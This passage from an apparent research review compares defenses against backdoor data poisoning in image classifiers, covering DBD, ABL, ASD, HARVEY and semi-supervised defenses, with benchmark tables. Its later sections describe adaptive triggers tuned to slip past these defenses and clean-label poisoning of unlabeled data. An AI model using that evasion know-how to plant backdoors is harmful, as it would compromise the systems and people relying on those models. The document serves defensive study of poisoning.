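*TimeGuard* (2026) extends pool-based training from image classification to time-series forecasting, in which a model predicts future values, such as electricity demand, from past ones. Earlier work had extended ABL to time-series classification, where each series still has a class label. In forecasting, the defender has no class label to remove, because the training target is the later part of the series itself. *TimeGuard* trains on pools channel by channel, where a channel is one of several series recorded together, such as the readings of one sensor. If an attacker alters only a few channels, the defender could keep the clean data recorded at the same time in the others.

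## What comparisons by other researchers report, 2022 to 2026

Researchers who introduce these defenses nearly always report attack success rates of a few percent or less. When other researchers run the same defenses, the results vary much more. DBD is the clearest case, and two groups have rerun it in detail. Gao and colleagues compared it with their own defense, ASD, and Wu and colleagues included it in their benchmark.

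### BackdoorBench pairs every attack with every defense

Wu and colleagues built BackdoorBench because papers usually compared a new method with only a few earlier ones, on few networks and datasets. The first version, from 2022, has eight attacks and nine defenses. The researchers ran each attack against each defense, and without any defense, at poisoning rates of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10 percent. They repeated this on four datasets and five networks, for a total of 8,000 runs.

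Six of the attacks change labels: BadNets, Blended, WaNet, the input-aware attack, SSBA and LF. SSBA hides a different, nearly invisible pattern in each image. LF uses a smooth pattern without the fine, sharp detail that makes many triggers detectable. The other two attacks, the label-consistent attack and SIG, keep the correct labels. The target class is always the first in the list, "airplane" on CIFAR-10.

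The DBD results are in a separate document, *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, where Wu, Chen and colleagues also explain how they chose the settings. They used the values that each method's designers recommended. Where there were none, they looked for values that reproduced the published results, then kept them for all other tests. They did not search for the best settings against each attack, because a defender would have no rule for finding them.

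It is unclear whether Wu and colleagues used augmentation, meaning random crops and flips. They write that they trained all the networks without extras such as augmentation, but their main network reached 93.9 percent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10, which is high for training without it, and the extended version of the benchmark attributes the slow learning of the BadNets patch to augmentation. They probably counted crops and flips as part of basic training.

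The extended version contains 20 attacks and 32 defenses. Wu and colleagues tested 12 of these attacks against 16 of the defenses and report 11,492 results. The 32 defenses include DBD and D-ST, but not ASD, *The Victim and The Beneficiary* or PIPD. Baoyuan Wu, the benchmark's lead author, co-authored both DBD and D-ST, so rivalry is unlikely to explain any poor scores they receive.

### In the benchmark, DBD fails as the poisoning rate rises

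The table gives the attack success rate against DBD on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, the benchmark's main network. All values are percentages, and the averages are over the eight attacks.

| Attack | 0.1% poisoned | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Blended | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| WaNet | 2.6 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 9.9 | 6.6 |
| Input-aware | 13.2 | 3.8 | 14.4 | 6.1 | 8.5 |
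| SSBA | 4.4 | 7.0 | 1.1 | 11.3 | 99.5 |
| LF | 9.5 | 3.6 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 99.7 |
| Label-consistent | 3.3 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| SIG | 0.1 | 72.4 | 67.8 | 95.6 | 100.0 |
| Average with DBD | 4.7 | 11.3 | 14.1 | 30.8 | 52.0 |
| Average without a defense | 20.7 | 51.5 | 74.4 | 94.2 | 97.3 |

At a poisoning rate of 1 percent, DBD stopped or greatly weakened every attack except SIG. At 10 percent, four of the eight attacks succeeded almost every time despite DBD. But Huang and colleagues found that DBD still prevented the backdoor at 20 percent.

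In the extended version, Wu and colleagues also found that attacks usually succeeded more often against DBD and D-ST as the poisoning rate increased. They suggest that sorting misses more poisoned images when there are more of them. Chen, Wu and Wang had found the opposite for BadNets, which succeeded more often against D-ST at a poisoning rate of 5 percent than at 20 percent.

The four attacks that defeated DBD at a 10 percent poisoning rate all spread their trigger over the whole picture. SimCLR's crops remove such triggers less reliably than they remove a small patch. When more images carry the trigger, the classifier layer can more easily learn from any traces left in the features. WaNet also alters the whole picture, but it moves pixels instead of adding a pattern, and its success rate never exceeded 10 percent.

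The failure against Blended is the most surprising, because Huang and colleagues reported that the attack succeeded only 1.73 percent of the time at a 5 percent poisoning rate. Wu and colleagues used a stronger trigger in the benchmark, giving the Hello Kitty picture 20 percent of the weight at every pixel, whereas Huang and colleagues gave it 10 percent. Blended also succeeded more than 99 percent of the time with three other networks at both 5 and 10 percent poisoning, so the failure was not a single bad run. At 1 percent poisoning, its success rate across the four networks was between 3 and 21 percent.

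The two clean-label results at 10 percent are also unusual because the attacker altered all 5,000 airplanes in the training set, which make up a tenth of CIFAR-10's training images. A network trained on this data without a defense was only about 84.5 percent accurate, compared with the usual 93 to 94 percent. The difference is roughly one class's share of the images, because the network had never seen an unaltered airplane. No method of sorting the images could find clean airplanes in this dataset.

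### The benchmark's version of DBD trains badly

DBD's clean accuracy was much lower in the benchmark than elsewhere. It averaged 75.4 percent over the 40 runs in the table, with a range of 51.0 to 89.7 percent. In Huang and colleagues' own experiments on CIFAR-10, it was about 90 to 92 percent.

Shorter training may account for part of the difference. Wu and colleagues list 100 epochs of SimCLR and 10 for the classifier layer, as in the original, but their general setting of 100 epochs suggests that fine-tuning lasted about half as long as the original 190. Shorter fine-tuning can't easily explain the whole difference, because Huang and colleagues reached about 82 percent before any fine-tuning, with a frozen SimCLR backbone and a trained classifier layer, while the full procedure in the benchmark usually ended below that.

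Clean accuracy also varies more than the poisoning could cause. At a rate of 0.1 percent, the attacker alters only 50 of the 50,000 images, yet clean accuracy was 71.6 percent under BadNets and 87.8 percent under WaNet. The two datasets are almost identical, so the 16-point gap must come from unstable training.

This instability makes some of the low attack success rates misleading. With 0.5 percent WaNet poisoning, the attack success rate was exactly zero, robust accuracy was 72.59 percent and clean accuracy was 64.90 percent. Robust accuracy covers only the nine classes other than airplane. If the network was equally accurate on ordinary pictures of those classes, they would contribute 0.9 × 72.59 = 65.3 points to clean accuracy. That is slightly more than the total, so the network must have recognized almost no airplanes. Airplane is the attacker's target class, so a network that never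 answers "airplane" has an attack success rate of zero whether or not it responds to the trigger.

The same calculation for BadNets at 0.5 percent suggests that the network recognized about 16 percent of airplanes. DBD's trusted pool may have ended up with almost no airplanes, just as it may have ended up with almost no cats in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

With VGG-19, DBD ended at exactly 10.00 percent clean accuracy under all eight attacks and at all five poisoning rates, which means that the network gave the same answer to every image. In about half of these runs the answer was "airplane" and the attack success rate was 100 percent. In the others the answer was a different class and the attack success rate was zero, the same as for a perfect defense. Wu and colleagues set these results aside because DBD was unstable on VGG-19 without batch normalization, a step that keeps the values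 inside a network in a steady range. Training was stable once they added this step.

DBD sometimes created a backdoor where ordinary training had not. EfficientNet-B3 learned CIFAR-10 poorly in the benchmark, and at 10 percent poisoning the BadNets attack succeeded 9.5 percent of the time without a defense and 94.3 percent of the time with DBD. The success rate of SSBA rose from 24.4 to 99.3 percent. EfficientNet probably trained too poorly without DBD to learn the trigger, and DBD's extra stages gave it more opportunity to do so.

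### How DBD compares with deletion and repair

The benchmark is still useful for comparing different kinds of defense under the same attacks. The next table shows average results, in percent, over the eight attacks on CIFAR-10, with a 5 percent poisoning rate and PreAct-ResNet18.

| Defense | What it does | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.9 | 94.2 |
| Activation clustering | Deletes images whose features form a separate cluster | 90.4 | 91.7 |
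| Spectral signatures | Deletes images whose features are outliers in their class | 91.9 | 90.4 |
| ABL | Unlearns the images with the lowest loss | 68.5 | 48.2 |
| DBD | Drops the labels of half the images | 78.0 | 30.8 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | Removes neurons that are sensitive to small changes in their weights | 87.3 | 3.0 |

Both deletion methods left most of the backdoors in place. They sort the images by the features of a network that has trained on the false labels, then treat every remaining label as correct. Wang and colleagues' experiment with 32 leftover poisoned images showed that missing even a few is enough to create a backdoor. DBD did much better than both, despite its poor training.

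Adversarial neuron pruning did better than DBD on both measures. It repairs a trained network that has a backdoor, using 2,500 images known to be clean (5 percent of the training set), while DBD uses none. On this evidence, a defender with that many clean images could repair the network instead of changing how it is trained.

ABL's average combines four attacks in which the attack success rate was below 0.1 percent with four in which it was above 92 percent. Wu and colleagues looked at the 500 images that ABL isolated under the label-consistent attack. At a 10 percent poisoning rate, all 500 were poisoned. At 5 percent, all 500 were clean, so ABL unlearned clean images and did not remove the backdoor.

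### In the ASD paper, DBD either works or fails completely

Gao and colleagues tested DBD against six attacks on four datasets, at the usual poisoning rates. Their clean accuracy nearly matches the original results, with 90.6 to 92.3 percent on CIFAR-10, while the benchmark's does not. Their version of DBD is therefore probably closer than the benchmark's to what Huang and colleagues intended. The table shows the attack success rate against DBD in percent, with average clean accuracy in the last two rows.

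| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet subset | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Blended | 0.7 | 99.9 | 100 | 0.7 |
| WaNet | 0 | 0 | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| Input-aware | 100 | 100 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Refool | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Label-consistent | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Average ASR | 17.0 | 33.4 | 18.4 | 0.8 |
| Clean accuracy, DBD | 91.5 | 90.8 | 82.0 | 90.6 |
| Clean accuracy, no defense | 94.2 | 97.4 | 80.0 | 91.4 |

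Of the 24 results, 19 are at or below 2.5 percent, four are about 100 percent, and only WaNet on the ImageNet subset is in between. The averages therefore describe DBD's performance poorly. On CIFAR-10, the input-aware attack raises DBD's average to 17.0 percent. Over the other five attacks, DBD averages 0.4 percent and ASD averages 1.1 percent.

DBD also reduced accuracy on GTSRB by 6.6 points on average, far more than on the other datasets. Traffic signs differ in color and in small symbols, but SimCLR trains the network to treat strongly recolored and cropped copies of an image as the same picture. The network may therefore ignore details that matter more for signs than for cats and trucks. Uneven class sizes could also contribute.

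Gao and colleagues attribute the failures to DBD's second stage, which trains the classifier layer on the false labels. They measured the "split rate" of poisoned images under the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10 and report a maximum of 9.2 percent for DBD, against 1.1 percent for ASD. If the rate is a share of the 25,000 trusted images, DBD would have trusted 2,300 of the 2,500 poisoned images and kept their false labels.

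The all-or-nothing pattern fits how DBD redraws its pools. A few poisoned images in the trusted pool may do no harm, but above some number they bring in more at every epoch. So two runs that start with slightly different pools could end with one near 0 percent and the other near 100 percent.

Such a tipping point may also help explain the largest disagreement between the two groups. On the ImageNet subset, Huang and colleagues found that Blended succeeded against DBD 0.16 percent of the time, while Gao and colleagues found that it succeeded 100 percent of the time. Both groups poisoned 5 percent of the images and gave the trigger 10 percent of the weight in the blended image. The trigger is unlikely to be the main difference, because Gao and colleagues used a random noise pattern on this dataset and say their choice of pattern and weight follows earlier work, including the DBD paper. Clean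 accuracy was also nearly the same, at 81.63 and 82.3 percent.

Training length can't be the whole explanation, though it is the most obvious difference. Gao and colleagues trained SimCLR for much longer, which gives a network more time to learn that the noise pattern helps it match two copies of the same picture. But they used the same noise pattern and the same long training on the face photographs, and there the attack succeeded only 0.7 percent of the time.

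The subsets also differ slightly, with 38,859 training images in one and 38,939 in the other. The two groups may have chosen different classes, which could make the target class easier to recognize in one subset than in the other. Repeating both setups several times would settle the question, but neither group's main results include repeated runs for this pair.

### Researchers disagree about the same defense and attack

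The next table shows both groups' results on CIFAR-10. Each pair of numbers gives clean accuracy and then attack success rate, in percent. Where two poisoning rates appear, Gao and colleagues used the first and Wu and colleagues used the second.

| Defense | Attack | Poisoning rate | Gao and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBD | BadNets | 5% | 92.3 / 0.8 | 87.7 / 2.1 |
| DBD | Blended | 5% | 91.7 / 0.7 | 75.0 / 100.0 |
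| DBD | WaNet | 5% | 91.4 / 0 | 72.2 / 9.9 |
| DBD | Input-aware | 5% | 91.6 / 100 | 76.2 / 6.1 |
| DBD | Label-consistent | 2.5%, 5% | 90.6 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 5.8 |
| ABL | BadNets | 5% | 93.8 / 1.1 | 84.1 / 0.0 |
| ABL | Blended | 5% | 91.9 / 1.6 | 65.8 / 0.0 |
| ABL | WaNet | 5% | 84.1 / 2.2 | 69.5 / 95.2 |
| ABL | Input-aware | 5% | 93.4 / 5.1 | 58.1 / 92.6 |
| ABL | Label-consistent | 2.5%, 5% | 86.6 / 1.3 | 75.9 / 99.4 |

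The two groups agree on BadNets but on little else, and they disagree about which defense is better. Averaged over these five attacks, Gao and colleagues measured a lower attack success rate for ABL (2.3 percent) than for DBD (20.3 percent), while Wu and colleagues measured a lower rate for DBD (24.8 percent) than for ABL (57.4 percent).

Tuning probably explains much of the difference for ABL. Gao and colleagues tried six values of ABL's loss cutoff for each attack, from 0 to 0.5, and report the best result. They say they did this to be fair to a competitor. But a real defender cannot measure the attack success rate and would have to pick one value in advance, as Wu and colleagues did. For DBD, both groups used fixed settings.

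ABL sometimes failed even with this generous tuning. On the face photographs, attacks against it succeeded 50.3 percent of the time on average, and the Blended attack succeeded 96.7 percent.

The results for the input-aware attack are harder to reconcile, because here Wu and colleagues' poorly trained DBD did far better. The two groups may have used different versions of the attack. Wu and colleagues list a setting for the extra, correctly labeled images that tie each trigger to its own picture, while Gao and colleagues mention only that they trained the trigger network before using it to make the poisoned images. Without the extra images, the triggers would be easier to learn and more alike. With no defense, the attack succeeded 100 percent of the time for Gao and colleagues and 90.2 percent for Wu and colleagues, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

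WaNet varies in a similar way, since researchers can keep or drop its noise mode. A name such as "WaNet" or "Blended" therefore refers to a family of attacks, and a defense that stops one version can fail against another.

In the ASD paper, DBD defended better than ASD against two further attacks. SSBA succeeded 0.5 percent of the time against DBD and 2.1 percent against ASD. An input-aware attack that relabels each class as the next succeeded 0.2 percent of the time against DBD and 3.6 percent against ASD. However, DBD's clean accuracy under SSBA was only 83.2 percent, about 8 points lower than in most of its other runs.

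Gao and colleagues also tested whether a simpler change to training would be enough. CutMix, an augmentation that pastes parts of images into one another, kept accuracy at 95.4 percent but stopped only the label-consistent attack. The other five attacks each succeeded at least 99.3 percent of the time. A second method, which limits each image's influence on the network and adds random noise to the updates, reduced average attack success to 38.4 percent, but clean accuracy fell to 60.8 percent. On this evidence, heavily altering the images protects the network only if the defender also stops trusting the false labels.

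### DBD is slow, but less slow than the comparison suggests

Gao and colleagues also timed three defenses, and the table gives the total training time in seconds. They ran CIFAR-10 and GTSRB on one type of graphics card and the ImageNet subset on a faster type.

| Defense | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 3,200 | 2,275 | 3,855 |
| ASD | 9,990 | 8,210 | 27,030 |
| DBD | 45,850 | 38,637 | 223,100 |

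DBD took about 62 hours on the ImageNet subset, compared with 7.5 for ASD. Most of DBD's time went into 1,000 epochs of SimCLR, which took 30,000 of the 45,850 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 180,000 of the 223,100 on the ImageNet subset. With the 100 epochs that Huang and colleagues used, DBD would take about 18,850 and 61,100 seconds respectively, which is about twice as long as ASD instead of five to eight times as long.

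The rest of the gap comes from the number of fine-tuning epochs. DBD ran 190 epochs of MixMatch on CIFAR-10 and ASD ran 120, and an epoch took about 83 seconds in both.

ASD's reported time seems slightly too low, probably because it omits most of the time spent training copies of the network. In its last phase, ASD also trains a copy for one epoch on the whole dataset each time it redraws the pools. An ordinary training epoch on CIFAR-10 took ABL about 37 seconds, but ASD's last 30 epochs took only 30 seconds longer in total than the previous 30, or one second per copy. Including the missing time would add up to about 1,100 seconds, or 11 percent, and would not change the order of the methods.

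ABL's time also leaves out the search for its best setting. Six complete runs on CIFAR-10 would take 19,200 seconds, nearly twice ASD's total.

A faster version of DBD looks possible. Gao and colleagues used ASD's meta-split to shorten DBD's last stage from 190 epochs to 25. Combining this with 100 epochs of SimCLR would bring the total training time on CIFAR-10 to around 6,000 seconds, which is less than ASD needs, and would require no clean seed images. They tested the shorter last stage only with longer SimCLR training, so it is unknown whether the combination would be equally safe. HARVEY's total is lower still, at 0.95 hours (about 3,400 seconds), but Zhao and Wressnegger measured it on different hardware.

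### Most comparisons rest on single runs and small networks

Researchers who introduce a defense usually know it far better than the methods they compare it with. They can notice when their own training goes wrong and fix the settings, but may mistake a similar problem in a rival method for a weakness of that method. The benchmark avoids this bias, but no one adjusted DBD when its clean accuracy fell to 51 percent. A real defender would notice accuracy that low and run DBD again or change the settings.

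Comparisons rarely repeat their experiments. Wu and colleagues fixed the random seed at 0 for all 8,000 runs so that others could reproduce them exactly. They later repeated the tests of seven defenses with five different seeds. ABL's results varied widely at low poisoning rates because the images it isolated changed from run to run. DBD was not among the seven, although repetition would be especially informative for it because its accuracy is unstable and its results are all-or-nothing.

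Wu and colleagues compared four ways of choosing which images to poison, including random choice. At a 10 percent poisoning rate, the method usually made little difference, but at 1 percent it noticeably changed the attack's success rate. Two groups that run the same attack at a low rate can therefore get different results by chance, before either applies a defense.

In the extended benchmark, most defenses scored well against BadNets, but Blended remained difficult for most of them on all four datasets. A paper that tests mainly patch triggers, such as BadNets, will therefore report better results than one that includes a strong overlay, such as Blended. Most defenses also scored much lower on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on the three smaller datasets, yet CIFAR-10 remains the usual test.

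Results may not carry over to newer kinds of networks. Wu and colleagues tried ABL and two repair methods on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. The Blended attack succeeded 99.7 percent of the time without a defense and 99.8 percent of the time with ABL. The two repair methods lowered attack success in most cases but often cut clean accuracy to less than half. Wu and colleagues did not include DBD in this test.

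Nearly all of these scores also come from test images that carry exactly the same trigger as the training images. However, when Wu and colleagues trained an undefended network with a Blended trigger at 10 percent strength, the same trigger at 20 or 30 percent also activated the backdoor. An attacker could therefore poison the data with a faint overlay and later show the classifier a stronger one. If a defense leaves a weak trace of the backdoor, a test at the original strength could miss it.

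## What happens when the attacker knows the defense

Most of the attacks in the earlier tests were not designed to beat a particular defense. A real attacker can read the papers on DBD and ASD, download the code and design an adaptive attack, one meant to get around these defenses. The attacker can try to get poisoned images into the trusted pool, where they keep their false labels, or try to make the model guess the target label for images in the suspicious pool.

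### Triggers designed to fool the split

DBD relies on a network trained without labels to place a patched truck near other trucks. Huang and colleagues tested a trigger meant to prevent this by drawing the poisoned images together in the feature space, away from all the real classes. The classifier layer could then learn to label this cluster "cat", so the poisoned images would have a low loss and DBD would keep their labels.

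The attacker in this test has the whole clean dataset, knows the network's architecture and can use a trigger as large as the image. They cannot control the defender's training, so they must tune the trigger on a substitute backbone. The attack succeeded 99.70 percent of the time without a defense and 1.02 percent of the time against DBD. With DBD, the model's accuracy on clean images was 93.21 percent.

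It is unclear how strong this trigger was, but it probably left much of each picture visible. Huang and colleagues write that the attacker can change the content of the poisoned images completely. But if the trigger had replaced the pictures entirely, all the poisoned images would have been identical, and any network would have put them in one cluster.

Gao and colleagues aimed their first adaptive attack at the meta-split, which treats images as suspicious if their loss falls quickly when a copy of the model trains on the given labels. They tuned a faint pattern covering the whole image so that poisoned images would have small gradients on a clean substitute model. An image with a small gradient barely changes the model, so its loss should fall slowly, like that of a hard clean image. The attack succeeded 99.8 percent of the time without a defense and 1.4 percent of the time against ASD,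 where accuracy on clean images was 93.6 percent.

The second part of this attack's formula, which is meant to raise the gradients of clean images, has no effect because clean images don't contain the trigger and the substitute model is fixed.

Gao and colleagues also ran the attack at four strengths against three defenses. Strength is the largest change to any pixel, out of 255 brightness levels. The other values are attack success rates in percent.

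| Strength | ABL | DBD | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 99.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 99.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 32 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

At the highest strength, the trigger designed to attack ASD defeated DBD completely. It did far more damage to DBD than the trigger Huang and colleagues had designed to attack it, so DBD's success against their trigger is weak evidence that it can resist an attacker who knows the defense.

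### Poor transfer explains only part of the results

Both groups explain their results by saying that the attacker tunes the trigger on one network, and it has much less effect on the defender's network, which is trained from a different random start. Huang and colleagues call this the most probable reason, and Gao and colleagues call it a probable one. Neither group measured this, though they could have checked whether the poisoned images still formed a cluster on the defender's backbone or still had small gradients on the defender's model. They also do not report whether the triggers had the intended effect on the substitute models. The high success rates without a defense do not show that they did, because almost any pattern that covers the whole image would work as a trigger in ordinary training.

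Other results suggest that such triggers can transfer. ABL also trains a network that the attacker has never seen, and the tuned trigger defeated ABL at three of the four strengths. ABL flags images whose loss falls unusually fast, which the trigger was meant to hide. Huang and colleagues' explanation of why DBD stops the label-consistent attack also relies on transfer, because the attacker computes the perturbations on a separate network.

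Gao and colleagues give a more specific explanation in their appendix. How much a poisoned image resembles a clean one depends on the exact state of the model. ASD's model keeps changing as the pools change, so a trigger tuned for one state may stand out in the next. They also tried a substitute model trained with a semi-supervised loss, which is closer to what ASD does, but the attack still succeeded less than 5 percent of the time.

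A stronger test would give the attacker the full defense to practice against. The threat model doesn't rule this out, since the attacker has the data and both groups published their code. The trigger would have to work across many training runs and at many points within each run, instead of on one finished model. The researchers would also need to repeat their runs and report how many poisoned images entered the trusted pool. That count would help show whether the split kept poisoned images out or later training corrected for the ones it let in. Without such a test, the low attack success rates show only that these particular triggers failed.

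### A decoy for HARVEY

HARVEY looks for poison instead of clean images, so Zhao and Wressnegger tested a different kind of adaptive attack. The attacker replaces some of the clean training images with copies of a single picture of an airplane. A network learns a repeated picture very quickly, so the copies might look like poison and cause HARVEY to miss the real trigger.

Even with the decoy, the attacks rarely succeeded. When the target class was also "airplane", the six attacks succeeded between 0.64 and 2.57 percent of the time, with WaNet the most successful. When the target was "automobile", no attack succeeded more than 0.74 percent of the time. The decoy had a larger effect on clean accuracy, which fell to between 90.4 and 92.3 percent in the first case and between 88.1 and 90.9 percent in the second, compared with 93 to 94 percent without the decoy. Part of this loss is unavoidable,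 because the copies take the place of varied clean images.

This attack does not violate HARVEY's main assumption. The copies give the network something else that is easy to learn, but the trigger remains easy to learn, and HARVEY has no fixed limit on how many images it can isolate. A trigger that the network learns slowly would be a harder test. The one that defeated ABL would be a good one to try, because HARVEY also starts from the assumption that poisoned images have a low loss.

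An attacker could try to make another class look like the target. Such a decoy might be more effective against BSD, the defense by Shen and colleagues, because BSD has to identify the target label.

### How wrong guesses can rebuild the backdoor

The second weak point is that training on guessed labels weakens the backdoor only while the model guesses "truck" for a patched truck. If too many patched images keep the label "cat" in the trusted pool, the model starts to guess "cat" for the unlabeled patched images too, and training on those guesses makes its later guesses worse.

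MixMatch's sharpening step speeds this up by raising the probability of whichever class is already ahead. As a hypothetical example, suppose the model is undecided between "truck" and "cat" for a patched truck, and after each round of training it predicts exactly the sharpened guess from the round before. The table shows the probability of "cat" for two starting points.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
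|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few poisoned images in the trusted pool | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| More poisoned images in the trusted pool | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

The two cases start close together but end with opposite answers. Real training is slower and less tidy, because a model does not reach its targets in one round and thousands of clean truck images also train it to predict "truck".

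DBD and ASD add a second feedback loop because they keep redrawing their pools. In the first row, the cross-entropy loss on the false label "cat" rises from 0.8 to 3.2, so a ranking by loss will keep the image in the suspicious pool. In the second row, the loss falls from 0.6 to 0.04, so the image can enter the trusted pool with its false label.

Some reported failures of these defenses look like this process, including ASD's sudden failure against the Blended attack once four of its seeds were poisoned. Zhao and Wressnegger measured how much poison was in DBD's trusted pool on CIFAR-10 when 10 percent of the dataset was poisoned. Under BadNets and WaNet, a little under 3 percent of the pool was poisoned, and the attacks succeeded about 15 percent of the time. Under Blended, 11.6 percent of the pool was poisoned, or about 2,900 images, and the attack succeeded 99.9 percent of the time. A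 pool chosen at random would have contained less poison, about 10 percent. These figures cannot show whether the poison in the pool or the backdoor in the model came first, but in a feedback loop each increases the other.

Gao and colleagues aimed their second adaptive attack at the model's guesses. They tuned a trigger so that poisoned images would have nearly the same features as real images of the target class. If this worked, the model would guess "cat" for an image of a truck with the trigger, even without the false label. The attack succeeded 99.9 percent of the time without a defense and 1.5 percent of the time against ASD, with clean accuracy at 93.7 percent. They again attribute the low success rate to poor transfer from the substitute model, and the same doubts apply.

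### Attacks that poison only unlabeled images

Other researchers have studied attacks on semi-supervised learning itself. In their setting, a user carefully labels a small set of images and downloads a much larger set without labels. The attacker can alter only the unlabeled images, so instead of falsifying labels, the attacker has to influence the labels the model guesses for them.

*Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (Lee, Kao and colleagues, 2024) describes how such attacks became effective. Two early versions succeeded at most 33 and 37.5 percent of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the labeled images. A later one, by Shejwalkar and colleagues, reached about 97 percent by poisoning 0.2 percent of the data, or around 100 images on CIFAR-10.

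*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions that Shejwalkar and colleagues identified for an attack to succeed. The altered images must really belong to the target class. The trigger must be a repeating pattern that covers the whole image and survives noise and heavy alteration. A small patch fails because semi-supervised methods often crop it out or cover it.

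Dirty-label attacks use images from other classes, but the first condition rules these out because a model that sees an unlabeled truck with a trigger will guess "truck", which works against the attacker. If the picture shows a cat, the model correctly guesses "cat", the label the attack needs, and trains on that guess with the trigger present. The trigger appears in every altered cat image and is simpler than a cat's shape, so the model learns to rely on it.

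Wang and colleagues found that the success of an attack on FixMatch depends heavily on the type of trigger. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labeled images, a clean-label version of BadNets succeeded 13.4 percent of the time, while two repeating patterns succeeded 93.8 and 90.2 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues found that MixMatch, the method used in both DBD and ASD, is just as vulnerable, with an attack succeeding 98.14 percent of the time.

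### Defenses for the unlabeled images

Lee and colleagues proposed UPure, which alters all the unlabeled images before training. It splits each image into coarse and fine detail, adds noise to the finest detail, and reassembles the image. Repeating triggers depend on fine detail, whereas people and networks recognize a truck mainly from its coarser shapes. UPure does not need to identify the poisoned images or use additional clean data.

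On CIFAR-10, UPure reduced the attack's success against MixMatch from 98.14 to 0.20 percent, but clean accuracy fell from 92.71 to 87.57 percent. With FixMatch, attack success fell from 97.54 percent to zero, and clean accuracy dropped only from 92.80 to 91.05 percent. UPure worked less well with ReMixMatch, where the attack still succeeded 29.62 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues suspect the cause is a step in ReMixMatch that adjusts how often the model predicts each class.

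Wang and colleagues combined three measures in a method called Backdoor Invalidator. It blurs the images to weaken the trigger. Early in training, it teaches the model which classes an unlabeled image does not belong to, instead of which class it does. A model can easily learn to predict "cat" from a trigger, but learning to rule out nine other classes from it is harder. Later, the method blends unlabeled images with labeled ones from various classes, so the trigger appears alongside many different labels.

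Backdoor Invalidator lowered average attack success from 84.7 to 1.8 percent. The next table shows how each measure performed alone with FixMatch on CIFAR-10 against one of the repeating triggers. Values are percentages.

| Version | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Blurring only | 92.6 | 8.9 |
| Ruling out classes only | 86.4 | 1.2 |
| Blending only | 93.9 | 26.7 |
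| All three | 93.4 | 2.5 |

Ruling out classes gives the best protection but lowers accuracy by almost 8 points, most of which the full method recovers. The method loses almost no clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 accuracy fell from 71.1 to 65.4 percent under the same attack, although the paper's summary states that the method does not sacrifice clean accuracy.

The two papers report conflicting results for a much simpler remedy, fine-tuning the finished model on some clean labeled images. For attacks on FixMatch with CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues found that fine-tuning cut the success rate to 3.62 percent, while Wang and colleagues found that 86.5 percent of attacks still succeeded. Both groups took their trigger from Shejwalkar and colleagues, so the gap is more likely to come from differences in the fine-tuning than in the trigger.

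UPure and the blurring step both rely on the trigger consisting of fine detail. An attacker who knew this could choose a smoother pattern, which these filters would probably affect much less. But such a pattern might be less effective in semi-supervised training, so the attacker might not gain from the change.

### Do these attacks threaten DBD and ASD?

Huang and colleagues considered attacks on semi-supervised learning outside the scope of their work because the attack they cited required control over parts of the training besides the data. That reason does not apply to the attack by Shejwalkar and colleagues, which requires only altered images.

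Most of the conditions for that attack hold in DBD and ASD. The suspicious pool comes from the attacker's dataset, and the model trains on its own guesses for the images in it. The attacker can put a repeating pattern on real cats and leave their labels alone. The attacker does not control which pool these images end up in, but this may hardly matter, because the model will probably guess "cat" for those in the suspicious pool, and those in the trusted pool keep the label "cat".

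The main difference between these attack studies and the defenses is the number of labels. Wang and colleagues used 4,000 labeled images on CIFAR-10, whereas DBD and the later phases of ASD keep 25,000 labels, so the model's guesses about unlabeled images matter less there. ASD's warm-up is much closer to the conditions of the attack, with only 100 to 1,200 labeled images. Wang and colleagues report that attack success rises most sharply early in training, so ASD may be most exposed during its warm-up. The attacker in these studies cannot poison the labeled images, but an attacker facing DBD or ASD may also get poisoned images into the trusted pool.

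The main experiments in these four papers do not test the combination. Lee and colleagues and Wang and colleagues compare their methods mostly with ways of repairing a trained model, and leave out DBD and ASD. Huang and colleagues and Gao and colleagues use a small patch for their label-consistent attack, the kind of trigger that semi-supervised training resists best. The lowest poisoning rate in both of their papers is 0.6 percent, three times the rate that Shejwalkar and colleagues needed.

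The closest evidence comes from SIG, a clean-label attack that roughly meets all three conditions because its stripes cover the whole image. In BackdoorBench, SIG was the only attack that usually succeeded against DBD at a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent, but the benchmark had training problems, so this result is suggestive at best.

A defender could try adding UPure to DBD or ASD, since it only changes the images before training. But UPure lowered accuracy by 5 points with MixMatch, which is a lot to lose on a dataset that might contain no poison. Backdoor Invalidator would be harder to add because its blending step needs labeled images that someone has checked, and a trusted pool chosen by loss can still contain the trigger.
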